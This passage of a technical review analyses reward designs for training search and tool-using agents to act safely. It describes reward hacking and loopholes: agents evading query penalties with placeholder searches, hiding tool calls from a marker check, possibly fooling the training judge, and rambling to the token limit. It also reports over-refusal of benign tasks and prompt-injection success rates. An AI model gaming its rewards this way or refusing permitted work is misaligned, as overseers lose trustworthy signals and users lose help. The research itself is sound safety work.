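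Two filters give more direct evidence. When software skipped every unsafe query from the trained 7B agent, its harmful rates fell only from 32.4 to 30.5 per cent, from 36.3 to 31.1 and from 87.3 to 84.7, so most of the harm remained without those queries. Removing unsafe documents from the search results reduced the rates even less. A penalty during training could still achieve more than a filter, because it changes the model, which writes both the queries and the answer.

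### The reward for each query

The safety training mixed the 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming's training set. A factual question earned 1 for an exact answer, with a deduction of 0.1 for bad formatting. For a harmful request, a well-formatted run earned

$$r = \lambda_s\Big(r_{\text{final}} + \lambda_q \sum_{t} \eta^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\Big)$$

GPT-OSS-20B supplied both parts of this reward. It first judged whether the final answer was safe. An unsafe answer got $r_{\text{final}} = -1.5$, and a safe one got a helpfulness score: 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for general safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer. In a separate call, it labelled each query $q_t$ as safe, with $v(q_t) = +1$, or unsafe, with $v(q_t) = -3.5$. PPO training of the 7B model used the coefficients $\lambda_s = 0.5$ and $\lambda_q = 0.01$. The discount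 $\eta = 0.9$ made later queries count slightly less, and the agent could make at most three queries.

A run with one safe search query and a safe answer of helpfulness 3 earns a reward of $0.5 \times (3 + 0.01) = 1.505$. If the query is unsafe, the reward is $0.5 \times (3 - 0.035) = 1.4825$. The same answer without any search earns 1.5.

A safe query thus adds 0.0225 more to the reward than an unsafe one, while one point of helpfulness adds 0.5. By the break-even rule, the agent gets more reward from an unsafe query than a safe one if the unsafe query raises expected helpfulness by over 0.045 of a point more, so the penalty is a very weak prohibition. The bonus and the penalty can also combine to reward searching itself. If the judge labels a share $u$ of queries unsafe, the average query receives $1 - 4.5u$ before scaling, which is positive as long as $u$ is below 22 per cent.

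The trainer attaches each query's reward term to the last token of that query, so the credit goes to the query and the reasoning before it, not to the answer that follows. One weakness is that the judge rates only the text of the query, without the user's request. The judge is instructed to call doubtful cases unsafe, but a query that looks innocent out of context will pass even if it serves a harmful plan.

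### What the query term changed

For the 7B model under PPO, harmful answers fell from 32.4, 36.3 and 87.3 per cent after answer-only training to 2.2, 0.2 and 1.9 per cent with the full reward. The agent kept its accuracy on factual questions, scoring 54.9 per cent on TriviaQA under both rewards, 39.8 against 38.3 on HotpotQA, and 40.8 against 38.7 on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The 3B model's harmful rates fell only to 14.3, 15.0 and 48.9 per cent, so nearly half of the disguised requests still drew harmful answers.

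To see how each part of the reward affected the results, Zhan and colleagues also trained the 7B model without the query term, without the helpfulness score (so every safe answer earned a fixed 4), and without both. Each cell lists the three tests in the same order as before.

| Reward | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers | Runs with a search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 2.55 / 2.24 / 2.88 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 |
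| Full reward | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 2.69 / 2.65 / 2.16 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 |
| No query term | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 2.42 / 2.36 / 2.25 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 |
| No helpfulness score | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 1.81 / 1.70 / 1.45 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 |
| Neither | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 1.84 / 1.61 / 1.38 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 |

Judging the final answer accounts for most of the improvement. On the three tests, the reward without the query term achieves 78, 84 and 98 per cent of the full reduction in harm. Adding the query term reduces harm further, from 8.9, 5.8 and 3.6 per cent, and makes safe answers more helpful on two of the tests.

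Zhan and colleagues conclude that the term teaches the agent to search safely, and they show a case in which a safe query replaces an unsafe one. But the agent also seems to have learned to search less. On StrongREJECT, for example, the share of runs with a search fell from 27.9 to 4.9 per cent. Searching less may be a good response to a harmful request, but it is different from writing safer queries.

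The last two rows are unfavourable to the method. With the helpfulness score removed, adding the query term raises harm on two of the three tests, from 0.2 to 1.6 per cent on StrongREJECT and from 0.3 to 1.9 per cent on WildTeaming. It also raises helpfulness slightly on those two tests. Zhan and colleagues explain that a reward for safety alone encourages flat refusals and suppresses search, while the query term encourages searching and fuller answers but makes the agent somewhat less safe. The search rates are consistent with this explanation. On StrongREJECT, an agent trained without the helpfulness score or the query term searches in 1.4 per cent of runs, and adding the query term raises this to 19.9 per cent.

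The same term can therefore discourage or encourage searching, depending on the rest of the reward. If the agent already has a reason to search, because information makes its answers more helpful, the penalty on unsafe queries discourages searching. If every safe answer earns the same 4, a refusal earns 2.0 without a search and 2.005 after one safe query, so a safe run can gain only the bonus for searching. The bonus thus changes which behaviour is best, and Ng and colleagues proved that added rewards can have this effect.

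The numbers don't quite fit this explanation, however. On WildTeaming, the query term raised the share of runs with a search by 10.6 points and harm by 1.6 points. If the extra searches caused the extra harm, each had about a 15 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer. A harmful answer earns 2.75 less than a safe one, so the expected loss per search is about 0.41, against a bonus of 0.005. An agent that maximised this reward would not search. Perhaps PPO learns more readily from the bonus, which arrives at the query, than from the loss for a harmful answer, which arrives only at the end of the run.

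Chance is another possible explanation. The reported figures are averages of three runs, but so are those for the untrained models, so the runs are probably repeated tests of one trained model. Averages over repeated tests don't capture how much results vary between training runs, and that variation could easily produce differences of one or two points. The main comparison is better supported, because Zhan and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda_q$ and every positive value gave less harm and more helpful answers than zero.

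They also trained the 7B model with the full reward under GRPO, with $\lambda_s$ reduced to 0.1, and reached harmful rates of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. Under GRPO a small query term can have a disproportionately large effect, because normalisation magnifies it in groups whose answers all score the same. They ran no GRPO comparison without the query term, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

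Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests. On 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound dangerous but aren't, the agent refused 1.0 per cent after answer-only training, 12.1 per cent with the full reward, and 27.3 per cent when the helpfulness score was removed from that reward. A refusal scores only 1 out of 4 under the full reward, so the helpfulness score limits these refusals but doesn't eliminate them.

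### The judge that trained the agent also graded it

GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers both for the training rewards and for the harmful rates in the tests. An agent that had learned to write answers this judge wrongly passes would therefore look safe in the results. Zhan and colleagues labelled 192 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 89.1 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the judge is wrong on about one answer in nine, its scores can't establish a harmful rate of 0.2 per cent.

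When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the agents instead, harm was 7.2, 5.9 and 15.7 per cent with the full reward, compared with 34.5, 40.6 and 91.5 per cent with answer-only training. The reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent instead of more than 90, which still supports the conclusion that the training makes the agent much safer.

But the judges disagree more about the agent trained on GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts than about the answer-only agent. For the answer-only agent, the harmful rate is 2 to 4 points higher when Claude judges than when GPT-OSS-20B does. For the trained agent, it is 5.0, 5.7 and 13.8 points higher, with the widest gap on WildTeaming, which supplied the harmful requests for training. The agent may have learned to give harmful answers that GPT-OSS-20B misses, or it may give more borderline answers, on which judges naturally differ.

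The gains in helpfulness disappear when Claude scores the answers instead of GPT-OSS-20B. On the first two tests, GPT-OSS-20B's helpfulness scores for safe answers rose from 2.55 to 2.69 and from 2.24 to 2.65. Claude's scores fell from 2.38 to 2.27 on the first test and stayed at 2.04 on the second.

Claude graded the untrained agent, the answer-only agent and the full method, but not the versions with parts of the reward removed. The evidence for the query term therefore comes only from the training judge. The term appears to lower harmful rates by 6.7, 5.6 and 1.7 points on the three tests, but on two of them the judges disagree about the full method by at least as much. The query term may well help, but a judge that was not used in training should confirm it.

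### A penalty computed from the model's internal state

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) derived a penalty on unsafe queries from a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text, rather than from a judge. Before training, they collected a chat model's hidden states at the point where it begins a search query, in both harmful and harmless cases. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one gives a direction $d$ in the space of hidden states. The further a state points along $d$, the more it resembles the start of a harmful search.

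During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads each run up to the marker that opens a query. The reward is then

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \hat{h}\cdot\hat{d}\,\big)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ scores the final answer, $\hat{h}$ is the copy's hidden state at the marker, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{d}$ is the direction, scaled the same way. Because the copy stops at the marker, the penalty depends on the request and the reasoning that lead up to the query, and not on the words of the query itself. It takes one pass through the copy and one dot product. Yang and colleagues put the extra computation at 0.3 per cent per training step. A judge would have to generate a verdict for each query.

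The experiments tested the penalty with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Ordinary search training had made both models write more harmful queries when a short prompt or prefilled text pushed them to search before they could refuse. A penalty of $\lambda = 16$ restored the safety of their queries to the level of the original chat models, with little loss of accuracy on factual questions. This was the target, though matching the original models does not mean the queries are safe. The trained models tended to turn dangerous requests into queries about consequences, ethics or prevention.

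The models learned this from harmless questions alone. Only 9.7 per cent of Qwen's training queries and 13.6 per cent of Llama's fell on the harmful side, and their average projection was about 0.04. At $\lambda = 16$ that gives a penalty of 0.64, more than half the reward for a right answer. In Zhan and colleagues' setup, an unsafe query lowers the agent's reward by only 0.0175 compared with not searching.

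Yang and colleagues also tried adding 8,000 harmful requests that were scored with the penalty but no task reward. This worked about as well as training on harmless data alone. Training only on harmful requests, with the penalty as the sole reward, failed. The model either stopped searching or sent the placeholder word "query" to the search engine. Both were easy ways to avoid the penalty, and good searches earned no reward.

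As a control, the researchers replaced the direction with a random one, and safety did not recover. They take this as proof that the specific direction matters. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection onto the random direction, so the penalty was zero throughout. The control therefore amounts to training without a penalty, and it doesn't show whether an equally large penalty on some other set of queries would have worked. A better control would have used a random direction that penalised about one query in ten.

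The evaluation improves on that of Zhan and colleagues by using a separate judge model, Prometheus-2, to grade the queries. Prometheus-2 had played no part in the reward, so the agent could not have learned its errors. However, the tests used the same trigger that had exposed the problem. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the penalty withstands attacks designed to evade it, and whether it works for tools other than search.

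### Why a flat penalty per search goes wrong

Searching also takes time and money, and training an agent on answers alone does not discourage unnecessary searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way and found that by step 50 it searched on nearly every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

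Tang and colleagues tried deducting a fixed amount from the reward for every search. Accuracy stayed below that of answer-only training and then collapsed around step 250, as the agent gave up searches it needed. A fixed penalty can't adjust to the value of a search, which depends on the question and on how capable the agent is at the time. In their experiment, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300.

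Their own method sorts the questions before it penalises anything. For each question, the current agent makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search enabled. If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question doesn't need one. If none of those is right but at least one attempt with search is, the question does. All other questions remain undetermined. A run with $N$ searches then earns

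$$R = F_1 + \mathbb{1}[F_1 = 1]\,R_{\text{search}}, \qquad R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N & \text{search not needed}\\ -0.05\,\max(0,\,N - N_{\min}) & \text{search needed}\\ 0 & \text{undetermined}\end{cases}$$

$F_1$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference, and equals 1 for a full match. $N_{\min}$ is the fewest searches used in any correct run of the search-enabled group. The deduction therefore applies only to correct answers, and only to searches beyond the number the question seems to require.

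Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, let the sign of the search term depend on the outcome:

$$R_{\text{query}} = \begin{cases} -\max(1,\,N) & \text{answer correct}\\ \min(5,\,N) & \text{answer wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $N$ counts only queries of moderate length that differ enough from one another, and the trainer multiplies the term by 0.01. A correct run loses a little reward for each query after the first, while a wrong run gains a little for each, up to five, on the theory that it should have searched more. The term fades to zero over the first 150 training steps. Smaller parts of the reward cover formatting and the notes the agent keeps on its search results.

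Suppose four runs attempt a question that needs two searches. The table compares a flat penalty of 0.05 with the rewards used by Tang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. It omits the formatting and note-taking terms and shows Li and colleagues' reward as it is at the start of training. The GRPO advantage is in brackets.

| Run | Flat penalty | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
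| Right, 2 searches | 0.90 (+1.09) | 1.00 (+1.10) | 0.98 (+1.02) |
| Right, 4 searches | 0.80 (+0.88) | 0.90 (+0.89) | 0.96 (+0.98) |
| Wrong, no search | 0 (−0.78) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.04) |
| Wrong, 4 searches | −0.20 (−1.19) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.04 (−0.96) |

Of the two wrong runs, the flat penalty scores the one that gives up immediately above the one that makes an honest attempt. Tang and colleagues score them equally, and Li and colleagues score the attempt slightly higher. When all four runs fail, normalisation makes even a small flat penalty reinforce the run that searched least. The outcome-dependent sign reinforces the run that searched most, and Tang and colleagues give all four an advantage of zero. On hard questions, where most groups fail, a flat penalty therefore mainly trains the model not to search.

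Both alternatives have loopholes. In Tang and colleagues' method, a lucky guess can distort the estimate of how many searches a question needs. If three search-enabled runs find the answer with two searches each and a fourth guesses it without searching, the estimate, $N_{\min}$, falls to zero. The guess then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each run that searched gets −0.58. The method also deducts for unneeded searches only when $F_1$ equals 1, so a less exact answer can earn more. On a question that needs no search, an exact two-word answer after five searches earns 0.75. The same answer with a superfluous third word has an $F_1$ of 0.8 and earns more because it avoids the deduction. Li and colleagues' method rewards failing agents for additional distinct queries, even if the queries are useless.

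### Accuracy and the number of searches

Tang and colleagues compared their reward with answer-only GRPO on seven sets of factual questions. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the figures are averages over the seven sets.

| Model | Answer-only: accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Selective penalty: accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 2.26 | 45.8 | 1.13 |
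| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 2.94 | 48.7 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 2.21 | 52.8 | 1.25 |

Cutting searches by half or two thirds lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Tang and colleagues say this reduces searches without compromising accuracy, which is fair for easy questions. On TriviaQA, the 7B agent went from 2.26 searches to 0.56 and its accuracy didn't change. But its accuracy fell on questions that combine several facts, by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, so some of the searches it dropped there were evidently useful.

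The timing of the penalty mattered as much as its formula. The trainer applied the penalty only after accuracy had stopped improving under an answer-only reward, so that the agent could first learn to use the search engine. With the penalty active from the start, the 3B agent made 0.95 searches per question and its accuracy fell from 45.8 to 40.9 per cent. The break-even rule predicts this for an agent whose searches don't yet help much. When the trainer sorted the questions only once, using the original model, accuracy was 42.8 per cent. The threshold for deciding that a question needs no search also affected accuracy, which was highest when two of the four attempts without search had to be right and 2 to 3 points lower when the threshold was one, three or four.

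Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and report an average exact-match accuracy of 42.0 per cent on the same seven sets, against 31.2 and 33.6 per cent for two versions of *Search-R1*. These figures aren't comparable with those based on GPT-4's verdicts, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. During training, the average number of searches fell from 1.53 to 1.32 while accuracy rose from about 36 to 41 per cent. The agent learned to make about 1.0 searches on simple questions and 1.54 on those that combine several facts, an adjustment that a flat penalty discourages.

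It is hard to say how much of this comes from the changing sign. Li and colleagues added their components one at a time in shorter training runs. Having the agent keep notes raised average accuracy from 34.4 to 36.3 per cent. The query component then raised it to 39.4, and a reward for formatting together with partial credit for answers raised it to 41.0. But the query component also includes the rules on length and variety, and the agent's queries became much shorter than those of *Search-R1*, about 50 characters compared with 90. Li and colleagues did not test the same rules with a flat penalty, so the 3.1-point gain can only be attributed to the query component as a whole.

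### Small deductions for faulty calls

A call can also be faulty in the plain sense that it has the wrong format or makes the tool return an error. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, deduct a little for each such turn. Their agent plans chemical syntheses. It works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients on sale, and calls a separate prediction model that proposes reactions. The reward at the end of a run is

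$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta_N - \delta_D + p & \text{complete route}\\ -1.5 & \text{no valid tool call in the whole run}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The term $p$ starts at zero and falls by 0.05 for every turn that contains a tool error or no valid call. $\delta_N$ penalises each call to the prediction model after the first 20 by 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. $\delta_D$ penalises the depth of the search, measured in reaction steps, in the same way. A run that finds a route with 30 predictions, two faulty turns and no depth penalty therefore receives a reward of $1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$.

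As in Tang and colleagues' reward, the deductions apply only to successful runs. A failed run with at least one valid call earns −1 however many calls it made, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. Because $p$ has no lower limit, a successful run can earn less than a failed one. For example, a successful run with 29 faulty turns and both other penalties at their maximum would earn −1.05. This is possible because runs can last up to 90 turns, but it should be rare because the software stops runs that make no progress for several turns.

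Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO that limits the update for a run as a whole instead of token by token. On 190 difficult molecules, the untrained model found a route at the first attempt for 4.4 per cent and the trained model for 53.3 per cent. With repeated attempts, the trained model solved 70.5 per cent on a budget of 100 different predictions per molecule and 85.1 per cent on a budget of 500. Removing the depth penalty lowered the last figure to 81.3 per cent and changed first-attempt success by about two points, no more than the spread between test runs. These results reflect the whole reward and a new set of tools, so they don't isolate the effect of the 0.05 deductions.

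At the start of training, about 11 per cent of the agent's calls went to tools that estimate properties such as how hard a molecule is to make. By step 10 that share was close to zero, although no term in the reward singled those tools out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent no longer needed them because the prediction tool already marks which ingredients can be bought.

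## Training experiments in which whole runs are scored for safety

A penalty on single calls suits actions that are bad in any context, but many actions are harmful only in some contexts. Deleting a folder, for example, is fine if the user has confirmed it but harmful if the agent misread the request. A refusal is also worth less if it comes after the damage is done. Several groups have therefore trained agents on a safety score for the whole run, which can cover the tool calls, their arguments and the final reply.

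### One correct pattern for each kind of request

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into three types. A well-formed run earns a reward of 1 if it follows the pattern for its request type and 0 otherwise.

| Request | Pattern that earns 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign | At least one valid tool call, without asking the user for permission |
| Malicious | A refusal, and no tool call |
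| Sensitive | A request for confirmation, then the call if the user agrees and no call if the user declines |

A simulator plays the user and answers yes or no at random. The confirmation pattern also applies when a tool returns text containing hidden malicious instructions.

At first, the rule for malicious requests only forbade tool calls, which the software recognised by a marker in the text. The agent could still attempt calls without writing the marker. Sha and colleagues closed this loophole by training a classifier to recognise refusals and rewarding the agent only if it refused.

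The rule for benign requests is looser because any valid call satisfies it. An agent that looks up the Norvane contract in the restricted folder gets the same score of 1 as an agent that opens the permitted summary.

Sha and colleagues trained a 7B and a 14B model on requests and tool outputs written by another language model. On their own test of malicious requests, the share handled correctly rose from 0.9 to 99.9 per cent for the 7B model and from 5.6 to 99.2 per cent for the 14B model. Both improved much less on a public benchmark of risky requests, the 7B model from 15.3 to 50.1 and the 14B model from 31.9 to 43.5.

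The agents' results on tool use are similarly split. The 14B agent rose from 75.0 to 94.6 per cent on the group's own test of ordinary tasks, but fell from 95.5 to 67.3 per cent on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model makes the right tool call. That fall is hard to reconcile with Sha and colleagues' claim that general performance doesn't degrade significantly. The agents seem to have learned the patterns of the training tasks better than the distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

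### Comparing runs in pairs

A rule with two outcomes doesn't measure how badly a run went wrong. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method from Microsoft Research, which replaces such a rule with a frozen judge that compares runs.

On each turn, the agent writes a plan. It also writes a separate passage checking the plan for risks if it decides the turn needs one. It then calls a tool, answers, or calls a special refusal tool that ends the run.

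For each training task the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o reads two complete attempts at a time, including the reasoning, and decides which is better or whether they are equal. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3 points against the other three. Under the judge's instructions, the agent should refuse harmful requests straight away, shouldn't refuse benign ones, and should help rather than refuse in doubtful cases.

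The full reward is

$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j) + r_{\text{fmt}} - \max\Big(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\Big)$$

where $P$ is the result of a comparison, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ gives up to 2 points for correct formatting, and $L$ is the number of tokens in a turn. An 800-token turn therefore loses as much reward as a lost comparison.

Agarwal and colleagues print one group of runs in full. In it, a user asks for a summary of recent research on sound-wave therapy, and the agent has tools for listing and reading files. The last column gives the GRPO advantage calculated from the judge's points alone.

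| Run | Against the other three | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: refuses, citing medical risk | Beats 2 and 3, loses to 4 | 2 | +0.63 |
| 2: answers in general terms from memory | Loses to 1, ties with 3 and 4 | 1 | −0.63 |
| 3: lists frequency ranges from memory | Loses to 1 and 4, ties with 2 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| 4: finds a research file, reads it and summarises it | Beats 1 and 3, ties with 2 | 2.5 | +1.26 |

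The best run wins, but the refusal beats two cautious answers even though the request is harmless, so training reinforces a refusal that the judge's instructions discourage. The verdicts are also inconsistent, because run 4 beats run 1 and run 1 beats run 2, but runs 4 and 2 tie.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the order in which the judge reads the runs. In one training run that Agarwal and colleagues checked, the judge preferred whichever run it read first about 60 per cent of the time. If position alone decided some comparisons and merit decided the rest, position decided about one in five. The trainer shuffles the order, so the preference adds noise but favours no particular kind of run.

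### Early refusals, late refusals and the least bad run

Agarwal and colleagues prefer comparing runs side by side over scoring each one separately, because separate scores can miss differences between runs that end the same way. For example, one agent might refuse a harmful request at once, while another follows it for three steps before refusing. They argue that the two runs may get the same score, but a judge that sees both will prefer the early refusal.

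To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a judge that read one run at a time. They also trained a version with pairwise judging but no separate safety check. They tested on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar benign ones, and on Agent Security Bench, which measures prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the user's message (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

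| Share of cases, or score | Untrained | One run at a time | Pairwise | Pairwise, no safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Harm score | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Direct injections that succeed | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Benign tasks refused | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
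| Benign tasks completed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The agent trained with pairwise judging is the safer one on all four safety measures. It also refuses more benign tasks and completes fewer, so part of the difference may be a greater readiness to refuse. GPT-4.1 scored AgentHarm against the benchmark's own rubrics, and fixed rules scored Agent Security Bench, so the training judge, GPT-4o, graded neither test. The gains are therefore less likely to reflect the training judge's errors than the gains in *SafeSearch*, where one model both judged the training runs and graded the tests.

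The experiment doesn't settle the argument about scores, because the judge that read one run at a time could only answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and two verdicts can't rank three grades of behaviour. A judge that gave marks from 0 to 10 might have separated early from late refusals just as well, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't try one.

A ranking also discards how good the runs are in absolute terms. The points in a group of four always add up to six, however safe or unsafe the runs are. If all four break a safety rule and one stops before finishing, that run can win all its comparisons. With the other three tied, it gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces everything in it, including the unsafe call it made before it stopped. This may help early in training, when no run is fully safe and stopping late is progress, but this kind of reward doesn't show when even the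 best run is unacceptable.

In Agarwal and colleagues' results, attack success for indirect injection fell from 0.33 with the safety check to 0.24 without it, although they write that removing the check increases attack success for both kinds of injection.

The same reward had different effects on two other models. Phi-4, a cautious 14B model, refused 43 per cent of AgentHarm's benign tasks before training and 19 per cent after. It also became less safe, as its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94 to 88 per cent and the success rate of injections rose from 19 to 28 per cent for direct ones and from 28 to 39 per cent for indirect ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe the training as correcting each model's main weakness. That fits Phi-4's results on benign tasks, but the original model is the better choice for a user worried about injection.

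After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 85 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 44 per cent, largely because its reasoning was shorter. It also almost stopped using the safety check, which appeared in 0.1 per cent of its turns. The length penalty probably contributed. Before training, the model averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on AgentHarm's benign tasks, and a turn of that length would lose 1.9 points, almost as much as losing two comparisons.

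The loop can improve safety considerably without any training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the loop and the refusal tool through its prompt, it refused 92 per cent of harmful tasks, up from none, and its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. Their claim that the small trained models are safer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 holds only against versions of those two models without the loop or the refusal tool.

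### A rubric that code can apply

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each run an absolute, graded score. It adapts an approach that others had used for medical and scientific questions, and uses a separate rubric for every training task. GPT-5.1 writes both the tasks and their rubrics before training starts. Each rubric has up to four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what arguments it passes to them, whether its reply is safe, and whether it helps the user.

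Each dimension consists of yes-or-no criteria $c_{i,j}$ with weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The score for dimension $i$ is

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{i,j}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1$$

which runs from −1 if the run meets no criterion to +1 if it meets them all. The score for the run is the weighted average over the dimensions,

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the kind of task. On harmful tasks, they are 3 for tools, 0.5 for arguments, 2.5 for reply and 0 for helpfulness. In the same order, they are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5 on sensitive tasks, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 on benign ones. Breaching a criterion marked as strict also gives its whole dimension a penalty score.

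Code checks every criterion except whether the reply is a refusal, which a language model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judges. The code can check whether the agent called a required or forbidden tool, called tools in the right order, kept an amount below a limit, or wrote text that matches a forbidden pattern. GPT-5.1, which writes the rubric, can still make mistakes, but during training the policy can't use persuasive text to raise its score on the criteria that code checks. GPT-5.1 is instructed not to forbid a word such as "drugs", because a safe refusal may well contain it.

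Two penalties apply outside the rubric. A run that hits the token limit before it finishes gets −0.5 instead of a rubric score. A finished run loses 0.6 if the reasoning section of its last reply is empty. Loye and colleagues added this second penalty to stop the policy from dropping its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

The table compares these rewards on four hypothetical attempts at one harmful request. The first agent refuses at once, the second makes one forbidden call and then refuses, and the other two carry out the request in the same way. We assume that the rubric has one criterion each for tools, arguments and reply, none of them strict, and that all arguments are acceptable. We also assume that a pairwise judge ranks the runs as Agarwal and colleagues intend, and that a judge of the reply alone accepts any refusal. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

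| Run | Sha and colleagues' rule | Judge of the reply alone | Pairwise points | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 3 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+1.55) |
| Forbidden call, then refuses | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 2 (+0.47) | 0.00 (+0.22) |
| Carries out the request (two runs) | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.94) | −0.83 (−0.88) |

The rubric separates the early refusal from the late one without comparing runs, so a score can do what Agarwal and colleagues say only a ranking can. But it shares the ranking's weakness of giving the late refusal a positive advantage. If the first run were replaced by one in which a third agent carried out the request, that advantage would be +1.73 under either method. Sha and colleagues' rule would give all four runs 0, which avoids reinforcing the forbidden call, but the agent would learn nothing from them.

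The fixed −0.5 for unfinished runs creates a loophole. An agent that carries out the harmful request scores −0.83 in this example, so it would score higher by rambling until it reached the token limit.

On benign tasks, the rubric deters violations only weakly. Suppose the rubric for the Norvane question has an argument criterion against paths in the restricted folder. A right answer from the permitted summary scores 1, a right answer from the restricted file 0.78, and a wrong answer within the rules −0.33. By the break-even rule, the agent gains from opening the restricted file if that raises its chance of success by more than 17 percentage points. If the task were classified as sensitive, the threshold would be 80 points. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends heavily on how GPT-5.1 and its instructions classify a task.

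### What the rubric adds to a simple rule

Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign). They compared the rubric with an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' rule, and with a guard model (a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) that returned a single verdict of 1 or −1. Average risk is the mean score on four safety benchmarks, in per cent, and tool use is the score on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard.

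| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk / tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk / tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk / tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Simple rule | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Guard model's verdict | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
| Rubric | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, training with the rubric clearly produces the safest agent, though the simple rule reduces risk by 77 per cent as much. On Qwen3-14B, the rubric is ahead by only 1.6 points. Apart from models that collapsed, each figure comes from one training run, so a gap that small could be chance. Direct prompt injection succeeded about equally often against the two 14B agents, in 77.8 per cent of cases for the one trained with the rule and 78.0 per cent for the one trained with the rubric.

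The guard model was given only the request and the final reply, so the gap between 26.0 and 15.9 per cent reflects both reading the whole run and splitting the score into parts. A comparison with a guard model that was also given the tool calls would have separated the two effects.

On GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token, both simpler rewards made the agent collapse into producing repetitive text or making no tool calls at all. Loye and colleagues repeated these trainings with two more random seeds and saw the same collapse each time, which makes it one of their better-supported findings. The collapsed agents look safer than the working one because an agent that can't call a tool can't misuse one, so a safety score means little without a test of ordinary tool use.

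The reason the rubric survived is less clear. Harmful tasks make up 85 per cent of the training set, so every one of these rewards favours an agent that mostly refuses. One possible reason is that the rule gives 0 to every run that fails a benign task, while the rubric gives partial credit, which leaves some differences to learn from.

The rubric worked less well on fixed data. Loye and colleagues also sampled 12 runs per task from the untrained Qwen3-8B, kept the best and the worst by rubric score, and trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no new runs during training. Average risk for Qwen3-8B fell only to 37.6 per cent, and its tool use dropped to 60.7. The other two models collapsed.

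### Which parts of the rubric matter

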